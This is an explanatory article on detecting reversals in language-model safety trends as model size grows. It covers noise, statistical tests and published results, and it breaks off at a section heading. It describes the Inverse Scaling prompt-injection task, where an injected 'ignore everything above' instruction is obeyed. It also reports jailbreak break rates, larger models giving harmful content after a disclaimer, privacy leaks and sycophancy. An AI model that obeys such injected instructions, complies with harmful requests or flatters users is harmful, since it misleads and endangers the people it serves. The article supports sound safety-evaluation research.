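# Detecting Reversals in Safety Trends Before AI Models Are Scaled Further

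## The problem: a few models, a safety score and a decision to scale

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models cost far more to train than small ones, so developers usually train several small models first and measure how they behave, which can include how safe they are. Safety may improve from one size to the next and then get worse, and a developer would like to know about this reversal before paying for a larger model. Detecting it is difficult mostly because developers usually have only three to eight models to compare, and chance affects each measurement.

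A safety score is the percentage of test prompts that a model handles safely. A tester gives every model the same prompts, and a person or another model judges the responses against a written policy. Google DeepMind's policy in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, prohibits hate speech, harassment and dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide. Many researchers instead publish the violation rate, the percentage of responses that break the policy, so a violation rate of 8 percent is equivalent to a safety score of 92 percent.

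A high safety score can mislead, since a model that refused every request would score 100 and be useless. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which proposes a protocol for measuring how safety changes with model size, therefore sets joint upper limits on the violation rate, the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, and the loss of capability.

### Why developers train small models first

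A size ladder is a set of models of increasing size that a developer trains with nearly the same recipe, meaning the same kind of data, architecture and training settings. Developers build ladders mainly because small models are cheaper to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used experiments on models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters to choose the data mix and the size of its flagship model, which has 405 billion parameters. Each experiment took up to about 10²² arithmetic operations, while the flagship took 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as many. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers went further and tested every change to the pretraining recipe on a ladder of about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Their target model has 23 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any single token.

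Small models can predict much about how larger ones will perform. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1 percent of the compute used for two target models with 7 billion and 13 billion. From the small models, they predicted how often the targets would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of eight question sets. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Both errors exceed the 3-point fall in safety used as the running example below.

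A bigger obstacle to using such a forecast for safety is that the method can't predict a score that falls with model size. Bhagia and colleagues fitted one curve in which the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) falls as models grow, and a second in which accuracy rises as the loss falls. Together, the two curves always give a larger model at least the accuracy of a smaller one trained on the same amount of text. That is a sensible assumption for multiple-choice questions, but a safety score can fall as models get larger.

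Researchers plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the size by the same factor, because ratios of size seem to matter more than differences. In the standard result, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whether the model grows from 100 million to 200 million parameters or from 100 billion to 200 billion. The pattern holds over many orders of magnitude. A logarithmic axis also keeps the small models from crowding together. On a linear axis running up to 12 billion parameters, every model below 1.5 billion would fall in the left eighth of the plot.

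Canale finds no comparable law for safety, so the logarithmic size axis is a borrowed convention when used for a safety score. A score that falls from one size to the next does so on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, but the choice of axis affects how steep the fall is. The usual measure of steepness is the local slope, the change in score between two adjacent sizes divided by the change in the logarithm of size.

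### How many sizes a family contains

Published model families contain few sizes, and some follow a single training recipe only loosely. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes on the same data in the same order, which is about as consistent as public families get. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) covers seven open sizes, but Canale points out that these also differ in architecture and pretraining settings. Google DeepMind trained the four models in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens, from smallest to largest. Meta used the largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

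Some model families from 2026 are even harder to treat as series that differ only in size. Gemma 4 has four dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and one mixture-of-experts model, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, so its place on a size axis is unclear. The 12-billion-parameter model also has its own architecture. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, made their three sizes by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) traces all three to a 24-billion-parameter parent, which the developers pruned and distilled in stages instead of training each size from scratch. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, described in *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*, has eight models but mixes dense and mixture-of-experts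 designs.

| Family | Models | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 8 | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | Biderman and colleagues |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 7 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 4 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |
| Ministral 3 (2026) | 3 | 3B, 8B, 14B | Liu and colleagues |
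| Gemma 4 (2026) | 4 dense, 1 mixture-of-experts | 2.3B, 4.5B, 12B, 31B; 26B (3.8B active) | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 8, of both kinds | under 1B to 397B | *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* |

The counts vary slightly by source. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) lists five base models (models before post-training) for Llama 3 because it pools several releases, and two of them have 70 billion parameters. Pythia now has ten sizes, starting at 14 million parameters, according to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025).

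Canale asks that studies of safety and size use at least five model sizes spanning a factor of 100, all trained on the same data with the same recipe. Pythia meets that standard. Qwen2.5 has the sizes but not the uniform recipe, and Llama 3 has neither, with only three models spanning a factor of about 50. Much of the existing evidence also falls short, since most of the safety trends that Canale collected from the literature rest on two to five sizes. Developers also tend to publish less about safety than about capability. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives benchmark results for each size, but on safety it states only that violations were minimal at all sizes, which is not enough to test for a trend.

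### An example ladder

In the following invented example, a tester gives 2,000 prompts to each of six models. Each model is four times the size of the one before.

| Model | Relative size | Safe responses | Safety score (%) | Local slope (points per tenfold growth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,400 | 70 | |
| 2 | 4 | 1,560 | 78 | +13.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,680 | 84 | +10.0 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,760 | 88 | +6.6 |
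| 5 | 256 | 1,840 | 92 | +6.6 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 1,780 | 89 | −5.0 |

The last slope, for example, is −3 divided by 0.602, the base-10 logarithm of 4. Canale, who studies the effort needed to reach a safety target rather than the score itself, recommends publishing local slopes because a change of sign among them can indicate that a trend is reversing. Here the sign changes at the last step, where the score falls from 92 to 89 and the number of unsafe responses rises from 160 to 220, an increase of more than a third. The tests in the following sections all check whether this drop in the score is real.

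"Real" here refers to the true score, the percentage a model would score on an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. In a reversal, the true safety score rises with model size up to a certain size, called the peak, and falls beyond it. If the example ladder contains a reversal, the peak is probably near the fifth model.

Chance could also have produced the step, through prompt noise or run noise. Prompt noise is the error in a model's score from testing a finite number of prompts and responses. Run noise is the variation in the true score between models of the same size and recipe that differ only in the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters.

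### Three questions about the last step

Someone who sees a safety score of 92 followed by 89 may be asking whether the two models differ in safety, whether the trend has reversed, or whether it will reverse at a size nobody has trained yet. People often confuse these questions, which need different evidence.

Models 5 and 6 already exist, so a tester can find out whether they differ by running more prompts on both, with a precision limited only by the testing budget. A customer choosing between the two models needs no other information.

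Whether the trend has turned depends on the effect of model size, which a single training run may not show. Even if unlimited testing had shown that model 6 was truly worse than model 5, a new model 6 trained with a different random seed might not score below model 5, because run noise alone can put one model below its smaller neighbour. Testing on more prompts does not reduce this uncertainty, but adding training runs or model sizes does. A developer who would have raised the alarm over a fall at any of the example ladder's five steps has also had five chances to mistake noise for a reversal. An ordinary comparison of two models, chosen because their scores looked bad, does not account for the other four steps.

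The developer's decision depends on the question about larger models, which the developer cannot answer from the scores without assuming how the trend continues. The first five scores, 70, 78, 84, 88 and 92, rise at every step, so no test for a fall could find one. A developer who extrapolated the last step of 4 points would have expected model 6 to score 96, but it scored 89. With all six scores, the developer is in the same position with respect to a seventh model. Evidence that the trend has already turned is still useful, since a score past its peak may well keep falling, but predicting that it will is an extrapolation.

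### What a statistical test reports

A statistical test provisionally assumes a claim, called the null hypothesis, and compares it with the data. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as inconsistent with the null hypothesis as the observed data, if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.03 means that such data would turn up 3 times in 100 under the null hypothesis. People very often misread this as a 3 percent chance that the null hypothesis is true.

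The tester picks a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. Here, rejecting the null hypothesis means reporting a reversal. The false alarm rate is the probability of reporting a reversal when there is none, and a threshold of 0.05 is meant to hold it to 5 percent. Power is the probability of reporting a reversal of a stated size when there is one. A test may have high power to detect a fall of 10 points but very little to detect a fall of 3. With the same models and prompts, a stricter threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the power.

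The result then depends on the choice of null hypothesis. Many familiar trend tests use "size has no effect", which for six models means that all six true scores are equal. The example ladder shows why this null hypothesis is unsuitable for detecting a reversal. If the true scores were equal, all 720 orderings of the observed scores would be equally likely. The observed ordering has one of its fifteen pairs out of order (89 comes after 92), and only 6 of the 720 orderings have one such pair or none. A test that counts these pairs therefore gives a p-value of 6/720, or about 0.008, and rejects the null hypothesis. If model 6 had scored 95, with no fall anywhere, the p-value would be even lower, at 1/720, or about 0.001. The test detects that safety improves with size over most of the ladder, which was not in doubt, and it gives a stronger result when there is no reversal.

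The null hypothesis that matters is "never falls with size". In symbols, with θ₁ to θ₆ for the true scores from the smallest model to the largest, it is

θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ θ₃ ≤ θ₄ ≤ θ₅ ≤ θ₆.

Statisticians call a sequence of scores monotone if the scores never fall as the models get larger. Rejecting the hypothesis that the true scores are monotone means concluding that at least one larger model has a lower true score than a smaller one, which is much closer to what the developer wants to know.

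This hypothesis is harder to test because it covers ladders ranging from steep climbs to perfectly flat ones, and the false alarm rate has to stay within its limit for all of them. False alarms are most likely on flat stretches. When two neighbouring models have the same true score, noise puts the larger one below the smaller about half the time, but on a steep climb it seldom does. Safety scores often flatten as they approach 100, so a developer may face the difficult case at the top of the ladder, where it has to decide whether to scale further.

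The claim that the score "never falls" also rules out slightly more than a reversal. It excludes a score that falls from the first model onward and one that dips in the middle and recovers, though neither is a rise followed by a fall. In the example, there is little doubt that the score rose from 70 to 92, so the difference matters less, and the evidence for a reversal depends on the last step.

A high p-value does not show that the score never falls. If a test has, say, 30 percent power to detect a true fall of 3 points, it will miss 70 percent of such falls, so a developer learns very little from a non-significant result about whether the next model will be safer.

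## Reversals that have been reported as models grew

Researchers have reported trends that reversed as language models grew, some for the better and some for the worse. The evidence that safety can improve with size and then decline is weak. In most cases, researchers plotted three to eight models and saw the line bend, but did not test whether chance could explain it. Each point is also a single trained model, so random variation between training runs could explain any of these bends.

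### Prompt injection: better, then worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe how they chose eleven winners from 99 submissions. They ran the entries on several model families, including unreleased ones that entrants could not have tailored their tasks to.

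Most of the winning tasks got harder for larger models, but one, Prompt Injection, got easier before it got harder. Its prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise each sentence it receives, gives several worked examples, and warns it not to follow instructions in later sentences. The final sentence then contains an instruction, such as one to ignore everything above and list the seven dwarves. The model fails if it obeys this instruction instead of copying the sentence. This failure matters for any system that reads text from strangers, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page.

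McKenzie and colleagues measured the loss on the correct response, so lower is better. Loss was high in the smallest models, fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and then rose in every family. In families whose smallest model was already past that point, loss only rose. The turning point is about a tenth of the compute of Meta's largest preliminary experiments for Llama 3.

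They propose that the smallest models could not do the copying task, somewhat larger ones could follow the pattern in the examples, and still larger ones understood the injected instruction well enough to obey it. A growing ability to follow instructions would have improved performance at first and then worsened it. Models with extra training in following instructions had the highest loss at large sizes, which fits this account.

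This is the clearest published reversal in a behaviour close to safety, though McKenzie and colleagues identified it from a plot and did not test it. The result is also harder to interpret because it is measured in loss, which can rise when a larger model becomes more confident in its wrong answers, even if it gives no more of them. A safety score counts responses, so it would not reflect that change.

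### Worsening trends that recovered

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four of Google's PaLM models, with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on the eleven winning tasks. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

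Because of this recovery, someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have been too pessimistic about the largest one. The concern here is the opposite reversal, in which safety worsens after improving and extrapolation makes a developer too optimistic.

Of the six tasks that recovered, the largest PaLM model scored highest on Hindsight Neglect, in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking given its odds. In the prompt's examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question breaks this pattern, for instance with a bad bet that wins. From the smallest PaLM model to the largest, accuracy was 46.7, 20.0, 44.8 and 88.3 percent. McKenzie and colleagues recount a similar recovery reported by OpenAI, in which accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 percent with GPT-4. They doubt that GPT-4 belongs to the same series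 as its predecessors, so a change in how the model was built may explain the jump just as well as its size.

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task that resembles the real one. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is judging a bet by its outcome. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models have learned the distractor and do worse than chance, while large models have learned the real task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it, though grouping questions by difficulty might reveal such a shift. In Prompt Injection, models seem to acquire the wanted behaviour before the unwanted one, which would make performance rise and then fall as models grow.

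Labels such as "U-shaped" are less certain than they sound, because Wei and colleagues assigned them without a test and from only four models. On a 300-question task about negation, the scores from the smallest model to the largest were 43.7, 46.3, 29.0 and 40.0 percent, which they called U-shaped even though the first step goes up. On Prompt Injection, the loss rose from 0.3 to 1.8 to 2.2 and then fell to 1.7, but they counted it as a task that kept getting worse. The 1-billion-parameter model had also trained on only 40 billion tokens, against 780 billion for the other three, so the first step on every task combines the effects of model size and training data. An earlier version of the paper undercounted the U-shaped tasks because one author had accidentally swapped two scores.

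The Prompt Injection figures also show how easily a tester can miss a reversal when comparing a series of model sizes. The smallest of the four PaLM models already had the lowest loss, so a tester who had only PaLM would have seen no initial improvement. The contest included longer series, such as Anthropic's seven models, which started at 13 million parameters.

### Safety results from 2025 and 2026

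More recent studies measure safety directly. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 harmful queries to 19 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers conclude that safety improves with size at first but can decline with further growth. They cite a decline in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which they tested at eight sizes.

Their overall index is the average of two composite scores, not a percentage of prompts. The first, safety awareness, includes whether a model recognises harmful intent. The second, risk exposure, covers how harmful and usable its output is. Higher awareness and lower exposure both raise the index.

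| Qwen3 model | Safety awareness (higher is better) | Risk exposure (lower is better) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 36.2 | 62.0 | 37.1 |
| 1.7B | 49.9 | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| 4B | 54.1 | 24.9 | 64.6 |
| 8B | 59.6 | 26.5 | 66.6 |
| 14B | 65.3 | 23.4 | 71.0 |
| 32B | 56.3 | 16.7 | 69.8 |
| 30B, 3B active | 66.1 | 13.2 | 76.4 |
| 235B, 22B active | 50.0 | 41.9 | 54.0 |

Among the first six models, which are all dense, the index falls only at the last step, by 1.2 points. Risk exposure, the composite closer to a safety score, improves at that step, and by that measure the 32-billion-parameter model is the safest of the six. The index falls much further, by 22 points, between the two mixture-of-experts models, so the case for erosion depends heavily on one model with 235 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues attribute that model's result to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable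 model treats a harmful request as if it had a legitimate purpose. They did not test the reversal. In the DeepSeek-R1 series, which they also evaluated, the index rose at every step across seven sizes, from 33.8 to 51.4.

In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that safety got worse as models grew beyond 14 billion parameters when the prompt asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works step by step towards its answer. They tested three model families between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, using 2,652 prompts that ask a model to breach professional ethics in finance, law or medicine.

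The evidence for this reversal is also a plot. Kim and colleagues calculate their published slopes by fitting a straight line to each family, which cannot show a change in direction. Their error bars cover variation across five rounds of generating responses, but not across training runs. The largest Qwen3 model they tested has 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3 has no other dense model above 14 billion, so any decline in that family would be between only two model sizes.

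*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) gives exact figures for Google's Gemma 3 family. On 1,768 newly generated harmful prompts, the unsafe rates were 6.2, 8.6, 15.6 and 14.5 percent at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, or safety scores of 93.8, 91.4, 84.4 and 85.5. Safety fell from the first step, so these scores are evidence against the claim that safety never falls as models grow, but they are not a reversal because no rise came before the fall. The 9-point drop from 1 to 12 billion parameters is far too large to be prompt noise, but prompt noise alone could easily produce the 1-point recovery at 27 billion. Deniz and colleagues describe the trend without testing it.

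When they read the responses, they found that the larger model often added an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. The problem barely showed up with older prompts. On an existing leaderboard, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 93.3 and the largest 92.2, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with 8.3 points on the new prompts. Size may not be the only cause, because the larger Gemma 3 models were also trained on more text.

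The same four models show a different pattern on privacy. Deniz and colleagues gave them 5,000 prompts built around documents containing personal details and measured how well they withheld those details. The rates were 29.8, 23.9, 37.5 and 25.4 percent, from smallest to largest model. A second scoring method, with a language model as the judge, also showed a fall, a rise and another fall.

The average drops 12 points at the last step, from the 12-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter one. About two thirds of that drop comes from one of the six prompt types, in which the model has to redact a document and the leak rate rose from 23.3 percent to 71.4 percent. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of a reversal among the largest models than its size suggests. More prompts of the same six types would make the average more precise but wouldn't show whether the decline extends to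 other privacy tasks.

Other families in SSP-Bench give mixed results. In Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model was unsafe on 48.3 percent of the harmful prompts, and the 8-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate was about 15 percent lower. The two smallest models did not continue that pattern, so Deniz and colleagues place the worsening at the large end of the family. However, these Llama models come from several releases, so they are an imperfect comparison of model size. OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend, with an unsafe rate of 2.9 percent at 20 billion parameters and 0.6 percent at 120 billion.

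*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, included significance tests but did not test for a reversal. It scored 8,830 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is worse. In the 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model averaged 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In the 3.0 generation, the order reversed, with Pro averaging 1.46 and Flash 1.53.

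Both differences were statistically significant, and so was the change in the Pro–Flash gap between the generations. This is good evidence that the effect of size depends on the generation, which may reflect changes in training. It is weak evidence on whether the effect reverses as size grows, because each generation had only two models to compare. The judge was also one of the Gemini 3.0 models under test, although a judge from another company agreed with 93 percent of its pass-or-fail verdicts.

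Keough's averages for one category do cover three sizes. When users asked for praise and the model had no added instructions, the 2.5 models scored 3.88 for Flash-Lite (the smallest), 3.66 for Flash and 4.15 for Pro. Sycophancy therefore fell and then rose with size, as it would in a reversal. Three models and one category of prompts are weak evidence, so the pattern needs to be checked on new data.

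### How prompts and test settings change the shape

A tester can change the direction of a trend by changing only the prompt. Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompts for the four tasks on which accuracy had kept falling as PaLM grew. The trend became U-shaped on three of the tasks and flat on the fourth. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of these tasks and for Memo Trap, where the trend was already U-shaped without the added example.

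| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | One example, drawn at random | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Original | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | One example, drawn at random | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | One example, always the same | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
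| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | One example with step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

The choice of example also mattered on Pattern Matching Suppression, a task that asks a model to break a repeating sequence. The largest model reached 24.4 percent when each question came with a different random example, but stayed near zero when every question came with the same one.

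In the Memo Trap task, models must write a famous quotation with a changed ending. With the original prompt, PaLM's scores fell and then partly recovered as the model grew. With step-by-step reasoning, they rose steeply and then dropped by 8 points at the largest size. Wei and colleagues think the smallest model lacked the capacity to reason in steps, so part of that rise may have little to do with the task.

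McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 72 extra examples and found that they improved the trend on most tasks but made every model worse on a task about rounding numbers.

Several of the safety results also depend on the prompt. Kim and colleagues saw the decline beyond 14 billion parameters when they asked for ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. With their own method, which asks the model to list possible harms before it answers, the fitted slope was upward in all three families. Gao and colleagues compared the Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the risk level in the smallest model, lowered it in the mid-sized ones, and raised it in the 235-billion-parameter model. The apparent turn in Qwen3 could therefore differ between testing and actual use if testers run the models with reasoning and most users run them without it.

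Asking for shorter answers can change which models do better. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, studied 115 benchmark problems on which small models had beaten large ones. When the models were told to answer briefly, a 13-point lead for the small models on grade-school mathematics became an 8-point lead for the large ones. On science questions, a 27-point lead for the small models became a 16-point lead for the large ones.

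These tests measure capability, and the two flips involve only 13 and 11 problems. Hakim also picked the problems because small models did better on them, which exaggerates the gap under the original prompt. Asking for brevity hardly changed the gap on reading comprehension. The experiment still gives a reason to check, in a safety ladder, whether larger models lose points because they write more.

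Other differences in the test setup can matter as much as the prompt. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, performance fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. They plotted performance against loss on held-out text rather than model size, so the percentage does not carry over directly to a size ladder. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), choosing the metric carefully removes some but not all of this irregularity.

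Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On one, a set of common-sense questions, performance changed direction in the first group's results but improved smoothly in the second's. The groups had used some of the same training text, but they differed in details such as model architecture, question format and the number of answer choices. A developer who changes the prompt template or answer format between model sizes can therefore create a reversal that is unrelated to size. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the first group's results showed a trend, but the second group's did not because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

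## How much a safety score varies by chance

Many of the reported bends are only a few points high. To judge whether chance could have produced one, a developer needs to know how much a score varies when model size stays the same. The variation due to the choice of prompts is easy to calculate. Measuring the variation between training runs requires training the same model several times, which few developers do, though some recent studies have.

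### The variance of one score

Suppose a model responds safely to a proportion p of all possible prompts. If we score each safe response as 1 and each unsafe one as 0, a single score has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The prompt noise is the variance of the average of n independent scores, which is p(1 − p)/n.

The proportion p also depends on luck in training. Across repeated runs of one recipe at one size, it varies around an average with a variance of σ², which is the run noise. The two errors are unrelated, so their variances add:

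variance of a measured score = p(1 − p)/n + σ²

Testing on more prompts shrinks only the first term. For model 5 in the example ladder, p is 0.92 and n is 2,000, so the first term has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.61 points. With 8,000 prompts it would be 0.30 points. But if the run noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard deviation falls only from 2.09 to 2.02 points, and it stays above 2 however many prompts are used.

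### Why a significant difference may say little about size

Models 5 and 6 scored 92 and 89, a fall of 3 points. Prompt noise gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.93 points, so the fall is 3.2 standard deviations. If the two models were equally safe, a fall that big would occur about 6 times in 10,000. A tester can therefore be confident that this particular model 6 is less safe than this particular model 5.

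The effect of size is a difference between averages over training runs, so the run noise of both models also adds to the error. The table gives the chance of measuring a fall of 3 points or more when the two sizes are equally safe on average, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Run noise of each model (standard deviation, points) | Standard deviation of the difference (points) | Chance of such a fall, 2,000 prompts | Chance of such a fall, unlimited prompts |
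|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.06% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.69 | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.98 | 16% | 14% |
| 3.4 | 4.90 | 27% | 27% |

With run noise of 2 points, the fall is not unusual, however many prompts the tester uses. The last row uses a value measured in a study of models trained to refuse harmful requests.

### A study of 150 models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 public base models with 1 billion parameters each. The models cover 25 data recipes (sources of text with particular filtering and mixing), with three pretraining runs per recipe. These three runs differ in their random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models.

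Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A jailbreak prompt wraps a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a model's break rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that were not refusals. Chang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between two models' break rates across the prompts, corrected for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 means the same prompts break both models to the same relative degree.

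| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Pretraining again on the same data therefore changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as pretraining on different data. The researchers also gave the safety training to public base models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, all from one recipe. These models also matched much less closely when they came from different pretraining runs.

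Fixing the seed doesn't remove this variation. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the resulting models correlated with the originals and with each other at only 0.844. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences made two such runs diverge starting at the first training step.

The data matters more for the overall score, which is the score a size ladder uses. The data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the overall break rate, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are rough, with 95 percent intervals of 12 to 70, 16 to 59 and 11 to 37 percent, respectively. They also depend on the judge model. With Qwen3Guard as the judge instead, the recipe's share was 23 percent and the pretraining run's was 49 percent.

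For planning a ladder, the spread in percentage points is more useful than the shares.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3.5 |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 |
| Sampling of responses | 0.15 |

The last three combine to 3.44 points (interval 2.96 to 3.88), which is how far a single model typically lies from its recipe's average. Nearly all of this is run noise. If a family's recipe changes between sizes, variation between recipes adds to it. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the ranking differed from the one based on six-model averages 23 percent of the time.

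Their models also span three sizes, with repeated training runs at each size. Each size has 12 models, from three pretraining runs with four post-training seeds each. Here the safety score is the percentage of responses that WildGuard labelled as refusals.

| Parameters | Average safety score | Lowest and highest of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | 21.6 | 19.5 to 25.4 |
| 300M | 29.7 | 22.5 to 36.5 |
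| 1B | 50.9 | 48.1 to 53.8 |

The average rises by 8 points from the first size to the second. But a developer who trained only one model per size could have gotten 25.4 and then 22.5, a fall of about 3 points, even though the trend is clearly upward. The wide range at 300 million parameters may have a cause other than chance. Two of the three runs at that size continued past their planned length and may have had a different learning rate at the checkpoint the researchers used.

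The 3.4-point figure may not suit a model that scores 92, because the 1-billion-parameter models averaged about 47 by the same judge and scores near 100 have less room to vary. A plausible assumption is that luck in training shifts the log-odds of a safe response, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a similar amount at any score. The standard deviation is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p), or about 1.0 point at a score of 92 and 1.4 at 89. Under that assumption, a fall of 3 points between two equally safe sizes would happen about 6 percent of the time. A range of 1 to 3.4 points is a reasonable starting estimate for run noise, though it rests on small models and one post-training method.

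### Whether the training seed matters

PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison of capability across small model sizes, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly stable from seed to seed, but models with nearly the same score often got different questions right. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

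Two of the 50 runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and both had spikes in their loss during training. In a ladder with one run per size, the largest model would have had a 2 in 10 chance of being one of these outliers. Measures of gender bias varied much more between seeds than accuracy did, which van der Wal and colleagues attributed to unreliable benchmarks. None of these models had safety training, so the stable accuracy scores are weak evidence that safety scores are stable.

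Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the random seed changes a score. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They estimate the standard deviation at 4.4 points, but with three runs the 95 percent interval is 2.3 to 27.7.

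In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) found that the random seed explained at most 10 percent of the variance in the success of a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer. Most of the rest came from the sample of training data and from differences between runs with identical data and seed. On the hardest task, the data sample accounted for 48 percent of the variance.

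Much of the disagreement may be about which variation to attribute to the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained once per seed, so their 7.7 points include any variation that would have appeared with the seed held fixed. Sahu and Pandey separated the variation between seeds from the variation between runs of the same seed. The 0.844 correlation between models from repeated runs of one seed also suggests that much of what people attribute to the seed is variation from run to run. If a developer trains only one model per size, its scores include both kinds of variation.

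Run noise also depends on the behaviour being measured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three seeds, while the model always reasoned in Greek and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. An estimate of run noise based on accuracy may therefore be far too high or too low for a safety score.

### When training runs split into two groups

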